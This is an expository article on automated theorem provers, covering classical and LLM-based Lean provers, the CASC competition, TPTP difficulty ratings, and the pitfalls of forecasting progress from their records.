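# Forecasting machine mathematical reasoning from theorem prover competitions and benchmarks

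## What theorem provers do and how their progress is recorded

Automated theorem proving is the branch of computer science that studies programs that search for a proof of a given statement without human help. The field is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1954 the logician Martin Davis programmed a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to run a known procedure for deciding whether statements about the addition of whole numbers are true. According to Avigad's *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics*, the program ran poorly, but Davis reported that it had proved that the sum of two even numbers is even. Engineers now use theorem provers to verify hardware and software, and some mathematicians use them to check or find proofs. Since the 1990s developers have also tested these programs on shared problems and in yearly competitions, and the results form one of the longest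 performance records in AI.

That record covers two kinds of program. A classical prover works by logical search, without a language model. A Lean prover is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that writes proofs in the formal language Lean, which the Lean program then checks. Davis's theorem is small enough to trace through both kinds of prover.

### One theorem, two kinds of prover

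A whole number is even when it equals 2·z for some whole number z. The theorem is that if a and b are even, then a + b is even.

Most classical provers argue by contradiction. Bentkamp, Blanchette and colleagues, in *Mechanical Mathematicians*, describe the usual method in three steps: put the hypotheses and the negation of the goal into a standard form, keep adding consequences, and stop when a plain falsehood turns up. For Davis's theorem the program starts from four formulas:

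1. a = 2·m (a is even, and m names its half)
2. b = 2·n (likewise for b)
3. 2·x + 2·y = 2·(x + y), for all x and y (the distributive law, a known fact)
4. a + b ≠ 2·z, for all z (the negated goal: a + b is not even)

It then replaces equals by equals:

5. 2·m + b ≠ 2·z, from 4 and 1
6. 2·m + 2·n ≠ 2·z, from 5 and 2
7. 2·(m + n) ≠ 2·z, from 6 and 3, with x = m and y = n
8. a contradiction, from 7, with z = m + n

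The last two lines depend on finding values for the variables that make two expressions identical. This is called unification, and the algorithm John Alan Robinson published for it in 1965 made this style of proof practical. A real prover also ranks expressions by size, to replace larger ones with smaller ones, and may therefore take the steps in a different order.

The hard part, which the written proof doesn't show, is that the program isn't told which formulas to combine. From lines 1 and 3 it could just as well derive a + 2·y = 2·(m + y), and from there a + a = 2·(m + m), which is true but doesn't help. Every new formula can combine with the old ones, so the number of formulas grows very quickly. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, see this combinatorial explosion as the bottleneck that held back most symbolic methods. Provers limit the growth by discarding redundant formulas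 and using rules of thumb to choose what to try next. *Mechanical Mathematicians* counts that choice among the things that separate good provers from bad ones.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every formula, whether a proof exists. A prover with a complete set of rules will find a proof of any provable statement if it has enough time and memory, but it may run forever on an unprovable one. A classical prover's score therefore always depends on a time limit, and a failure means only that the program found no proof in the time allowed.

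A Lean prover goes about the same theorem by writing a text. The textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* proves this very theorem as a worked example, and one way to write the proof is:

```
def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ z, a = 2 * z

theorem even_add_even {a b : Nat}
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
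```

The first line defines "even", and the next two state the theorem. The last three lines are the proof. The first two of these name the halves of a and b as m and n. The third gives m + n as half of a + b and proves this by rewriting with the two hypotheses and the distributive law, which is called `Nat.mul_add` in Lean's library.

Suppose the language model leaves out the distributive law on its first try. Lean then rejects the file and returns what is left to prove, 2·m + 2·n = 2·(m + n). The model gets this message as new input, adds the missing fact and tries again. *Goedel-Architect* (2026), a recent system, instructs its model to follow this cycle of compiling, reading the errors, patching and compiling again. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, built a Lean prover at Meta that mainly repeats this cycle until a separate validator accepts the proof or the money set aside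 for the problem runs out. After each rejected submission, a model summarizes the verified progress and failed ideas, and the prover continues from that summary. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, use a similar loop, with notes on past failures and a search tool for Mathlib, the large shared library of mathematics in Lean.

A classical prover takes only valid steps, and it fails when there are too many of them to search through for a proof. A language model instead makes a few large guesses, any of which may be wrong, and relies on the checker to reject the wrong ones.

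### Logics, solvers and proof assistants

Classical provers differ in the logic they can handle, which determines the problems they can be tested on. Propositional logic has only whole statements, each true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not". First-order logic adds objects and the phrases "for all" and "there exists", so it can express "every number has a successor". Higher-order logic lets those phrases range over functions and properties as well. Cantor's theorem, that no function from a set to its subsets reaches every subset, is naturally a higher-order statement because it is about all such functions. First-order provers can work on higher-order problems only after the problems are translated into first-order logic, and Bentkamp and colleagues found that the translated formulas are often so large that the provers run out of time.

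SAT solvers are specialised programs that decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a propositional formula makes it true. They are much faster than general provers on propositional problems, and mathematicians have used them on finite problems, such as colouring puzzles with a huge number of cases.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Mizar, is a program that checks every step of a proof that a person or machine has written in a formal language. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel decides whether the proof passes. This automatic checking makes formal mathematics convenient for measuring AI, because any laboratory can rerun the check. An ordinary written proof needs an expert to judge it, and experts can disagree or get tired.

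Some human judgement is still needed, because *The Lean Language Reference* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author meant. If the definition above read "a = z" instead of "a = 2 * z", every number would count as even, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of a worthless theorem. A submitted proof may also contain an extra assumption, or the placeholder `sorry`, which stands for an unfinished step. Automatic tools catch both. Goedel-Architect also keeps only the body of the submitted proof and attaches it to the original statement, so that the model cannot alter the theorem. The checker itself can have bugs. In July 2026 a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, passed Lean's kernel. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that the developers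 had a fix within an hour of receiving a small reproduction of the fault. Such bugs are rare enough that they do not affect most scores. Wrong statements are more common, because people write them by hand, hundreds at a time.

### Four kinds of record

A clean measurement of progress would change the programs but keep the problems, hardware and time limit fixed. None of the usual records fully meets this standard.

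| Record | Problems | Programs | Hardware and time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition at one date | Same for all entrants; new selection next time | Differ between entrants; new versions next time | Same for all entrants; can change between years |
| Growing library | Old ones stay, new ones join | Change | Can change over the years |
| Fixed benchmark | Stay the same, apart from corrections | Change | Each team chooses its own |
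| New exam | New every time | Change | Each team chooses its own |

Competitions are the best of these for ranking programs against each other, but they are poor for comparing years. The main example is CASC, the yearly contest of classical provers, where all ranked entrants run on the same computers with the same time limit per problem. *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (Sutcliffe, 2026) explains that the organisers leave out problems that nearly all programs or no programs solve, and fill up to half of each category with new ones. If all provers improved equally, the organisers would have to pick harder problems, and the winner's percentage might not change.

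A growing library collects problems, and results on them, over decades. The standard one for classical provers is TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), which also rates each problem's difficulty. The AI Index (2021), a yearly statistical report on AI, used TPTP to track the share of problems solved by any system from 1997 to 2020. This measure is generous because no single program has to solve all the problems counted. It can also mislead because the share changes when problems are added to the library. For example, if 8,000 of 10,000 problems are solved, the share is 80%. If the maintainers then add 2,000 problems, of which current provers solve 500, the share falls to 71% even though no program has become worse.

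Fixed benchmarks avoid this because their problems don't change. The best known are miniF2F and PutnamBench, two sets of competition problems written in Lean. The main difficulty with these benchmarks is accounting for effort. Researchers usually report pass@k, the share of theorems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds, but an attempt has no standard size. Moalla and colleagues point out that one attempt by Goedel-Architect may include 16 revisions of its proof plan, while one attempt by Requena and colleagues' agent may include 50 rounds of repair, and both count as pass@1. A higher score may therefore come from a better program or from more spending, and distinguishing the two requires a comparison at equal cost.

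Models trained before the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates or the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad cannot have been trained on the answers to those exams, because the problems did not yet exist. However, the Putnam has only twelve problems and the Olympiad six, so success rates on them are imprecise. If we treat the problems as a random draw from a large pool, the standard error of a success rate p on n problems is √(p(1−p)/n). For a system that solves half of such problems, this is about 20 percentage points on six problems and 14 on twelve, compared with 2 on the 672 problems of PutnamBench. The formula does not account for changes in the exam's difficulty from year to year.

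### Reading a series of scores

Saturation, contamination and tuning can make any of these records misleading. A test is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. (Logicians also use "saturation" for the unrelated method of deriving consequences until a contradiction appears.) A test is contaminated when its problems or their solutions are in the data on which developers trained a system. Tuning means adjusting a prover's settings to known test problems, so that its score overstates how well it would do on new ones. This can happen without leaked answers or bad faith, for example when a developer tries a hundred settings on a public library and keeps the best.

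A jump is a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicts, and it is best measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If scores rose by 3 points a year and a new system adds 15 at once, the gain equals five years of progress. This only works if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, and near the top it does not. Going from 50% to 59% means solving 18% of the remaining problems, while going from 90% to 99% means solving 90% of them.

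Log-odds are a common remedy. For a success rate p,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p/(1 − p) is the number of solved problems for each unsolved one. A rate of 50% gives 0, 90% gives 2.2 and 99% gives 4.6; 10% gives −2.2. On this scale the step from 50% to 59% is 0.36 and the step from 90% to 99% is 2.4, more than six times as large. Equal steps multiply the ratio of solved to unsolved problems by the same factor, wherever on the scale they start.

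The log-odds scale is undefined at 0% and 100%, so it cannot represent a perfect score. It also magnifies noise near those extremes. The standard error in log-odds is roughly 1/√(n·p(1−p)), where n is the number of problems and p is the success rate. On 672 problems, that is 0.08 at a success rate of 50% and 0.39 at 99%. Near 99%, a handful of wrongly written statements that cannot be validly proved may affect scores more than the difference between two systems does.

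Forecasting from these records requires choosing which series to extend and on which scale, and estimating the error. A fixed benchmark allows clean comparisons but leaves little room for improvement once scores approach the maximum, while a competition can run for decades with scores that do not measure quite the same thing from year to year. The choice of scale can also change the forecast. If a system scored 80% last year and 90% this year, a straight line through the percentages predicts 100% next year and an impossible 110% the year after, whereas a straight line through the log-odds predicts about 95% next year. Sampling formulas give only a lower bound on the error because they assume that the trend will hold. Applying the same forecasting rule to earlier years shows how often such trends have held and how far the forecasts missed.

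## The yearly prover competition, 1996 to 2026

The CADE ATP System Competition (CASC) began at Rutgers University in 1996. TPTP's *Organization* lists a competition every year since, two of them online. Geoff Sutcliffe of the University of Miami organises it with a panel of researchers who oversee the rules. The thirty-first competition took place in Lisbon on 27 July 2026, with 23 programs.

### How a competition works

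The organisers divide the contest by type of logic, so that every entrant in a division can attempt all of its problems. In 2026 there were four divisions. Two covered theorems, one in first-order logic and one in higher-order logic. The third, unit equality, had problems made up only of equations, such as proving from the group axioms that a group is commutative if x·x = 1 for every x. In the fourth, the statement did not follow from the axioms, and the program had to show this with a counterexample. For example, it could disprove "every group is commutative" by giving the multiplication table of a non-commutative group with six elements.

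Each program runs on one problem at a time, using one eight-core processor and the same settings for a whole division. Under the rules Sutcliffe sets out, the time limit is at least two minutes per problem, and a run log from TPTP (2026) has a limit of three. The limit applies to elapsed time, not computing time, so a program that uses all eight cores has an advantage. The contest has to fit into about six hours of one conference day. In that time the 60 available processors can complete 7,200 three-minute runs, so the organisers use a few hundred problems per division instead of the whole library.

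The program that solves the most problems with an acceptable proof or counterexample wins its division. A proof must start from the given formulas, avoid circular steps and list exactly the earlier lines that each step uses. In TPTP's results for 2025, the prover iProver solved 367 first-order problems and another prover, E, solved 364, but E finished ahead because only 278 of iProver's solutions had proofs that counted. Before the contest, the organisers also test each prover on some false statements and exclude any prover that "proves" one, unless its developers repair it in time.

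### How the organisers choose the problems

The problems come from TPTP, which rates each one's difficulty by how many current provers fail on it. The organisers draw from problems rated between 0.21 and 0.99, which leaves out those that nearly all provers or no provers solve. They choose at random but limit how many come from any one family of near-identical problems. If a category needs 400 problems and the library has three large families that fit, at most 400/(3 + 1) = 100 can come from each.

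Several rules make it harder to win by preparing for particular problems. Sutcliffe releases the new version of the library only after the competition has started, so entrants have not seen its new problems, which can make up as much as half of each category. Developers must not store information about individual problems in their programs. The organisers also remove comments, shuffle the formulas and reverse equations at random, so a = 2·m in the library may reach the prover as 2·m = a.

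New problems have become scarce. In TPTP's results for 2002, 63 of the 175 problems in the main division were new. The first-order division had no new problems in 2024 and 43 out of 500 in 2025. Developers can therefore test their provers beforehand on nearly all the problems that might come up, although they don't know which ones will. The 2025 winner, Vampire 5.0, solved 33 of the 43 new problems, and its predecessor, Vampire 4.9, solved 30. On the 457 older problems, Vampire 4.9 solved 436 and Vampire 5.0 solved 422. A forecaster would most like to know which version copes better with unfamiliar problems, but a difference of three out of 43 is too small to tell.

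### Why winning percentages do not form a trend

In 2002 the winner of the main division solved 158 of 175 problems, or 90%. In 2025 the winner of the first-order division, which has since become the main one, solved 455 of 500, or 91%. The organisers pick harder problems as provers get better, so similar scores 23 years apart don't mean that provers barely improved.

The winners' percentages are not easy to compare between years. Vampire 4.8, unchanged, solved 451 of 500 first-order problems in 2023 and 370 of 500 in 2024. The drop of 16 percentage points can only come from the problems or the conditions of the run. Sutcliffe is therefore too optimistic about these percentages when he writes in the 2026 proceedings that the continuity of the event makes performance comparisons between years "easily possible".

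Contests for related programs have the same difficulty. The SAT Competition ranks SAT solvers on a changing selection of formulas, and its score counts each unsolved formula as twice the time limit. SMT-COMP ranks SMT solvers, which handle formulas about numbers and data structures as well as true/false variables, and it has separate titles for single-core performance, parallel performance and answers within 24 seconds. One of its categories, UFNIA, combines "for all" and "there exists" with multiplication of whole numbers. In SMT-COMP's results for 2016, the best solver solved 2,273 of 2,319 UFNIA problems (98%). In SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the UFNIA division* for 2017, the best solver solved 2,561 of 3,308 (77%). In SMT-COMP's *UFNIA (Single Query Track)* (2025), the winner solved 3,772 of 6,313 (60%). Between 2016 and 2025, the set of problems nearly tripled and the entrants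 also changed.

### Old programs as fixed points

To allow comparisons over time, the organisers re-enter the previous year's winners, unranked, on the same problems and computers as the new programs. In the first-order division they also enter a November 2009 version of William McCune's Prover9. Comparing old and new programs within one year's contest comes close to the clean measurement in which only the program changes.

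The table below shows how many problems each division's new winner solved, followed by how many the previous winner solved. The figures come from TPTP's results for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The Sledgehammer problems come from a tool of that name, which generates them when users of the proof assistant Isabelle ask for automatic help.

| Division (number of problems) | 2023: new / previous | 2024: new / previous | 2025: new / previous |
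|---|---|---|---|
| First-order (500) | 451 / 448 | 471 / 370 | 455 / 466 |
| *Prover9 on the same problems* | *127* | *131* | *119* |
| Higher-order (500) | 452 / 438 | 463 / 447 | 449 / 455 |
| Unit equality (300) | 260 / 260 | 265 / 254 | 263 / 258 |
| First-order with arithmetic (200; 150 in 2025) | 154 / 148 | 164 / 136 | 131 / 123 |
| Sledgehammer (1,000) | 467 / 467 | 463 / 426 | 434 / 441 |

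The new winner was ahead in ten of these fifteen comparisons, tied in two and behind in three. The median gain was 2.8 percentage points. The gain was similar in 2002, when the winner solved six more of the 175 problems (3.4 points) than an earlier version of Vampire.

Even these modest steps may be slightly too large, for two reasons. The new winner is the ranked program that did best on this particular selection of problems, so it probably had some luck, whereas the old winner had its luck on a different selection. The ratings can also favour new programs. If developers submit a prover early and it solves a problem that no other prover had solved, the problem's rating falls below 1.00, which makes the problem eligible for the draw, and the old winner is likely to fail on it.

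In the 2024 first-order results, Vampire 4.9 solved 101 more problems than Vampire 4.8, a gain of 20 points or about seven years of typical steps. That would count as a jump, but it is less impressive given how the other entrants did. Vampire 4.9 was the only entrant to solve 28 of the problems, so others must have solved at least 73 of those that it solved and Vampire 4.8 did not. The selection was not harder for every prover, since Prover9 solved four more problems than the year before. Vampire 4.8 seems to have been particularly weak on this selection, almost entirely on problems with equations. The scores are compatible with either search settings that suited those problems badly or a fault in the run.

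The two kinds of fixed point also disagree about the overall rate. Suppose we want to know how much better Vampire 5.0, the 2025 winner, is than Vampire 4.8, the 2023 winner. One way is to compare each with Prover9 on the log-odds scale:

- 2023: ln(451/49) − ln(127/373) = 3.30
- 2025: ln(455/45) − ln(119/381) = 3.48

The gain is 0.18. The other way is to add up the steps between successive winners:

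- 2024: ln(471/29) − ln(370/130) = 1.74
- 2025: ln(455/45) − ln(466/34) = −0.30

This gives a gain of 1.44, eight times as much. The two figures differ because of the 2024 result, but leaving that year out would remove the only link between the two versions. Three years of first-order results are therefore too few to give a reliable rate of progress.

Prover9 is also an imperfect yardstick because it uses only one of the eight cores, which explains some of the gap between it and the winner, but not all of it. In 2025 Vampire 5.0 solved 183 problems using no more than one core's worth of computing time, while Prover9 solved 119 in total. The problem selection also exaggerates the gap, because the organisers leave out the easy problems on which an old prover does best.

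### Changes of leadership

The change looks more abrupt in the list of winners than in the scores. Nik Murzin writes in Sutcliffe's proceedings that Waldmeister won the unit equality division every time it was ranked between 1997 and 2014. Waldmeister is a specialist program that turns equations into one-way rules for simplifying expressions and adds further rules where two of them lead to different results. Murzin rebuilt its design for a 2026 entrant called FindProof. The organisers wondered in their closing slides for 2014, TPTP's *CASC-J7*, whether anyone would ever beat Waldmeister.

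By 2023 the leader was Twee, a newer program of the same specialist type, which solved 260 of 300 problems to Vampire's 255. Vampire, a general-purpose prover, then won by 265 to 257 in 2024 and by 263 to 258 in 2025. It had taken a title that specialists had held for decades, but the scores had moved by only a few problems. Murzin expected FindProof to finish in the middle of the field in 2026, behind provers whose developers had spent years tuning them for this division.

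Vampire has been winning divisions since 1999 and has 45 titles in all, more than any other prover, according to Vampire's *Our Trophies*. In 2025 it became the first program to win all eight divisions, according to *The Vampire theorem prover dominates all eight categories at the world championship* (2025), an announcement from CIIRC CTU, the Czech institute where part of the team works.

Vampire's sweep of all eight divisions in 2025 was less of a change than it sounds, because it had already won six of the seven divisions in 2024. In the seventh, for typed first-order statements that do not follow from their axioms, it solved 107 problems to iProver's 85 but lost because none of its solutions counted. In 2025 it solved 110 with solutions that did count, and it also won the division that the organisers had brought back that year. It won the unit equality and Sledgehammer divisions by five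 problems each, and a different random draw could have reversed either result. TU Wien's *Huge success for VAMPIRE* states that the program solved more problems than all its competitors combined, but this cannot be true of every division, because E alone solved 429 Sledgehammer problems to Vampire's 434.

Vampire won every division again in 2026. TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) describes the margin as wide but gives no scores. Olivier Roland, who entered a prover called mrs, tested the new version, Vampire 5.0.1, on problems representative of the 2025 contest. It solved 443 of 500 first-order problems and 243 of 300 unit equality problems. Vampire 5.0 had scored 455 and 263 in the 2025 contest. Roland did not reproduce the official conditions, so the lower numbers do not mean that the new version is worse, but they give no sign of a large improvement.

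Vampire 5.0.1 can use a neural network for part of its search to choose which formula to work on next, whereas earlier versions chose by rules of thumb. The developers trained these networks on the TPTP library and report that Vampire with the networks also beat the ordinary version on library problems held back from training. Vampire remains a classical prover, since the network only sets the order of the search and every step still follows a logical rule.

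### Small improvements and very hard problems

Ranking provers each year by how many problems they solve may encourage developers to polish existing programs instead of trying new ideas. The problem selection adds to this incentive, because a prover that solves a problem no other prover can gains nothing from it unless its developers submit the prover early enough to change the problem's rating. Programs built on new methods also tend to start far behind. SPASS-SCL 0.1, an early version of such a program from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, solved 11 of 500 first-order problems in 2025.

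Tuning an existing prover, by contrast, improves its results quickly. Kühlwein and Urban (2013), in *MaLeS*, explain that most provers solve a problem either very fast or not at all within a reasonable time, so it is often better to try many search strategies briefly than one for a long time. They used machine learning to choose the strategies and their order for three existing provers, which on average solved 8.67% more problems than with their default settings. For a prover that already solves 80% of problems, that would be a gain of about 7 percentage points, more than twice the typical yearly gain in CASC, without any new method of proof. Modern entrants tune their strategies extensively. For the 2026 version of E, Stephan Schulz tested about 1,615 strategies and kept 420.

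This does not prove that the competition holds back new ideas. Martin Suda, who prepared Vampire's set of strategies for 2025, told CIIRC CTU that the team had been working on neural guidance for several years. That work continued while Vampire was winning by other means. Better strategy selection is also progress for users if it carries over to their own problems, but we cannot tell from competition scores alone whether it does.

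The organisers answered the criticism with a division of very hard problems, called "I Challenge yoU", which ran in 2024 and 2025. Programs had more time there, and in 2025 one entrant needed about seven minutes for the only problem it solved. In 2024 Vampire 4.9 solved 59 of 80 problems and its closest rival solved 43. Vampire was the only entrant to solve 14 of its 59 (24%), compared with 6% of those it solved in the ordinary first-order division. Unusual abilities therefore counted for more in this division, as the organisers would have wanted.

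Progress was no faster on the harder problems, however. In 2025 Vampire 5.0 won by solving 69 of 101, while the previous year's version solved 70 and took less than half as long on average. Vampire 5.0 left 32 problems unsolved, so saturation cannot explain the lack of a gain. The 2026 programme did not include the division.

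## Difficulty ratings in the TPTP problem library

The competition's organisers calculate difficulty ratings by running the available provers on the whole TPTP library. Most problems stay in the library for decades, so a falling rating could show that provers have improved, whereas the winners' percentages are hard to compare because the selection of problems changes.

Geoff Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner began collecting problems for the TPTP library in 1990. Developers at the time tested their provers on small sets of problems they had picked themselves, and researchers sometimes abandoned good ideas after trying them on unsuitable problems. The first release appeared in November 1993, and the difficulty ratings followed in 1997. Version 9.2.0 contains 26,264 problems in 57 subject areas. *TPTP v9.3.0* (Sutcliffe, 2026) added another 727 in June 2026.

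### How the ratings work

The maintainers first divide the library into classes of similar problems, so that a prover built for equations does not count as failing on higher-order logic. The 2023 release had 223 of these classes. Within each class they drop every prover whose solved problems are a strict subset of another prover's, because otherwise weak provers would push up the rating of everything they fail on. The rating of a problem is the share of the remaining provers that fail:

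rating = (remaining provers that fail) / (all remaining provers)

Suppose that six provers, A to F, attempt a class of problems, and that E solves everything F solves and more, so F doesn't count toward the ratings. Of the other five, A and B solve a certain problem and C, D and E fail, so its rating is 3/5 = 0.60. The next year a new prover, G, solves a few problems that no other prover can, but fails on this one. The rating rises to 4/6 = 0.67, although the problem is the same and A and B still solve it.

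A rating can also fall without any additional prover solving the problem. If G solved everything that C and D solve, those two would drop out of the calculation, leaving A, B, E and G. The rating would then fall from 0.60 to 2/4 = 0.50. The progress that ratings show therefore depends heavily on which provers are counted.

The logic problem LCL038-1 is to prove that implication is transitive (if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r) from a single axiom by the logician Jan Łukasiewicz. According to *Investigations into Proof Structures* (2023), its rating was 1.00 in 1997 and 0.00 in 2006, and has since varied between 0.00 and 0.81. Some provers solved it in earlier versions but fail on it now. A problem can also be rated 1.00 after a program has solved it. A specialist prover solved the Robbins problem in 1996, but the problem still had that rating in 2024 because no general-purpose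 prover had solved it.

The maintainers also calculate a "monotonized" rating, which removes the rises by keeping each problem's lowest rating so far. The sequence 0.60, 0.67, 0.50, 0.55 becomes 0.60, 0.60, 0.50, 0.50. This is reasonable for a problem that goes from unsolved to solved, since the program that solved it still exists. For other problems, it overstates progress. If a rating varied at random between 0.40 and 0.60, the monotonized version would soon settle near 0.40. The average of these ratings can never rise, so a small decline is weak evidence of improvement.

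### Eight years of progress, 2015 to 2023

In 2024 the maintainers published an assessment of progress between the releases of November 2015 and June 2023. TPTP's *Overview of the Empirical Assessment* reports stronger progress from 2015 to 2018, less from 2019 to 2022 and more in 2023. The maintainers started from 2015 because by then the ratings were based on runs on similar computers, with a limit of 300 seconds of computing time on one processor. The collected results cover more than a million runs by 87 provers and variants.

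The assessment covers 25,325 problems. It excludes problems designed to suit or defeat a particular prover, and faulty problems that the maintainers later removed. The maintainers could not run all the older provers on the 4,486 problems added after 2015, so they copied each problem's first rating back to the earlier releases.

For 1,854 of these problems, the copied rating was 1.00. Copying it to earlier years assumes that if the provers of, say, 2020 failed on a problem, older ones would have failed too. This can exaggerate progress, because newer provers sometimes fail where older ones succeeded. Each of the other 2,632 problems had already been solved by at least one prover when it was added, and back-filling counts it as solved in 2015 too. This can hide progress, because if provers first became able to solve a problem in 2019 and it was added to the library in 2020, the record doesn't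 show the improvement. The maintainers think the overall effect may be slightly optimistic.

They used six measures. The first was a list of first solutions to problems that people cared about for their own sake. The next four were the average rating (raw and monotonized), the number of problems solved in each release, the share of problems that no prover had ever solved, and the share whose rating stayed at 0.00 from a given release onwards. The sixth was the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

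In this case the winnings are the problems that at least one prover solves. A prover's Shapley value is the average number of problems it adds to the group's total when provers join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. According to the AI Index, this is unfair to early provers, which lose credit when improved versions repeat their solutions. The temporal Shapley value corrects for this by adding older provers to the group before newer ones.

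For example, suppose ten problems are unsolved and two new provers arrive at the same time. One solves problems 1 and 2, and the other solves problems 2 and 3. Each prover gets credit for two problems if it is counted first and one if it is counted second, so each averages 1.5. The maintainers divide this average by the ten previously unsolved problems, which gives each prover 0.15 and the release as a whole 0.3.

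According to TPTP's *Five Data-based Results*, provers solved 19,762 of the 25,325 problems (78%) in the 2015 release and 20,227 (80%) in the 2023 release. Over those seven and a half years, the number of solved problems rose by 465 (1.8 percentage points, or 0.11 in log-odds), and the number of unsolved problems fell by 8%.

Provers solved 1,009 of the 5,563 initially unsolved problems in at least one later release, but the total number of solved problems rose by only 465 overall. So there must have been 544 problems that some prover had solved in an earlier release but that none solved in 2023.

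The maintainers also broke the results down into nine broad classes. "Clause form" in the table means that the formulas are already split into simple "or" statements, a step most provers otherwise do themselves. "Effectively propositional" problems are first-order problems that reduce to a finite number of true/false cases.

| Class | Problems | Solved in 2015 | Solved in 2023 | Solved for the first time in between |
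|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit equality | 1,140 | 1,020 | 1,049 | 34 |
| Other theorems in clause form | 4,441 | 3,873 | 3,966 | 178 |
| Non-theorems in clause form | 1,042 | 887 | 889 | 8 |
| Effectively propositional | 1,425 | 1,347 | 1,360 | 35 |
| First-order theorems | 7,202 | 6,086 | 6,235 | 298 |
| First-order non-theorems | 1,028 | 746 | 753 | 26 |
| Typed first-order theorems | 397 | 277 | 268 | 17 |
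| Typed theorems with arithmetic | 1,087 | 915 | 1,022 | 114 |
| Higher-order theorems | 3,183 | 2,722 | 2,814 | 156 |

These classes total 20,945 problems, so the overall counts must include problems outside them. The largest class, first-order theorems, had 298 first solutions but a net gain of only 149. Arithmetic accounted for more than a fifth of the net gain across the nine classes, most of it in a single release.

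Some of the first solutions were of interest to mathematicians. In 2019 the prover E proved a theorem in Alfred Tarski's version of geometry that Art Quaife had posed as a challenge 30 years earlier. Another old challenge was to show that four algebraic laws, the Moufang identities, are equivalent by proving each from the one before without using the others. Researchers did this in 2021 with Otter, which Prover9 had replaced well over a decade earlier, so the result reflects careful use of an old program rather than recent improvements in provers.

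### Gains and losses in single releases

Within a class, much of the gain often came from one or two provers. Vampire 4.2, which entered the record in 2017, solved 72 first-order theorems that no prover had solved before, because it prepared the formulas better before the search. It also solved 33 new problems in clause form. In the same release, Satallax 3.2, a higher-order prover, gained a procedure for selecting relevant axioms and could then solve some large problems that had been out of reach. SnakeForV, a variant of Vampire, solved 26 new clause-form problems in the 2023 release, which is one reason that year looks better than the previous four.

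The number of unit equality problems with a lasting rating of 0.00 rose from 38 in 2015 to 233 in 2023, and the maintainers credit Twee 2.0, added in 2016, with much of the early part of that rise. A new prover can bring a problem's rating down to 0.00 only if the provers that failed on it are no longer counted, for example because the new one solves everything they solve and more. Some of these problems may therefore have become "easy" because Twee displaced weaker provers. Waldmeister solved five unit equality problems for the first time in the same release, which is clearer evidence of new ability.

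Losses were just as uneven. Provers solved 1,034 unit equality problems in one release, 23 fewer in the next and 1,043 two releases later. The 23 lost problems had ratings above 0.90, meaning very few provers had solved them, so small changes to those provers were enough to lose them. A weaker version of CVC4, an SMT solver, seems to have caused most of a drop from 282 to 260 in the number of typed theorems solved. In another class, the number fell because the data for Prover9 were missing, for reasons the maintainers no longer remember.

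Sudden gains in one class and losses in another partly cancel out in the library-wide total. A forecaster who looked only at the rise from 78% to 80% would expect small, regular improvements, but a user with one type of problem might have seen no improvement for years and then a large gain, or a decline.

### The slowdown after 2015

TPTP's *Looking Back* compares average problem ratings in two periods. The averages clearly fell from 2010 to 2016 but not from 2015 to 2023. The comparison excludes problems whose rating stayed at 0.00 or 1.00 throughout, leaving 14,527 problems in the earlier period and 16,236 in the later one. The two sets differ, and the maintainers changed some details of the calculation in between, but the averages are close where the periods overlap.

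The AI Index series for 1997 to 2020 has a similar bend. In the earlier example, 2,000 new problems lowered the share of solved problems from 80% (8,000 of 10,000) to 71%. The AI Index avoids this drop by ignoring the 500 new problems that current provers solve and adding the 1,500 unsolved ones to the totals for all earlier years too. The share is then 8,000/11,500, or 70%, before and after the new problems are added.

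Progress on this measure was strongest between 2008 and 2013. Vampire, E and iProver improved on first-order problems, while new provers for typed and higher-order problems quickly solved the easiest ones. Progress on typed problems sped up again in 2014 and 2015, when Vampire became able to read them. After 2015 the share rose more slowly, and the AI Index found no sign of a breakthrough. A problem counts as solved from its first solution onwards, so the share cannot fall, and only changes in how fast it rises are informative. Sutcliffe and Suttner helped write that part of the AI Index and used the same library, so this measure isn't independent confirmation.

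Provers may have seemed to improve faster before 2015 only because the library was then receiving many new problems that were easy to solve. TPTP's *Progress in ATP* allows a rough check. It lists how many problems rated 1.00 were later solved, grouped by the library version in which each problem appeared and the version in which a prover first solved it. Each version stayed current for several years.

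| Version of the library | First solutions | Without problems new in that version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 566 | 307 |
| 5 (from 2010) | 1,044 | 592 |
| 6 | 540 | 308 |
| 7 | 212 | 183 |

New problems account for much of the peak in version 5, but the rise and fall remain when those problems are excluded. The size of the fall is uncertain because the versions lasted for different lengths of time and the figures for version 7 may be incomplete.

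Slow progress was already a concern in 2001, when Sutcliffe, Fuchs and Suttner observed in *Progress in Automated Theorem Proving, 1997–2001* that it leaves researchers struggling to tell whether a line of work is contributing anything and leads outsiders to lose interest. Progress from 2008 to 2013 may have been unusually fast, in which case the later rate is closer to normal.

### Whether more computing time would help

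The assessment does not adjust for computing power, because the maintainers argue that extra time adds few solutions. For each prover, they plot the times it took to solve problems in increasing order. The curve stays low for most of the problems and then turns sharply upwards at what they call the Peter Principle Point. Beyond that point, doubling the time limit adds very few solutions. If a time limit lies beyond this point for every prover, moderate differences in hardware should hardly affect the results.

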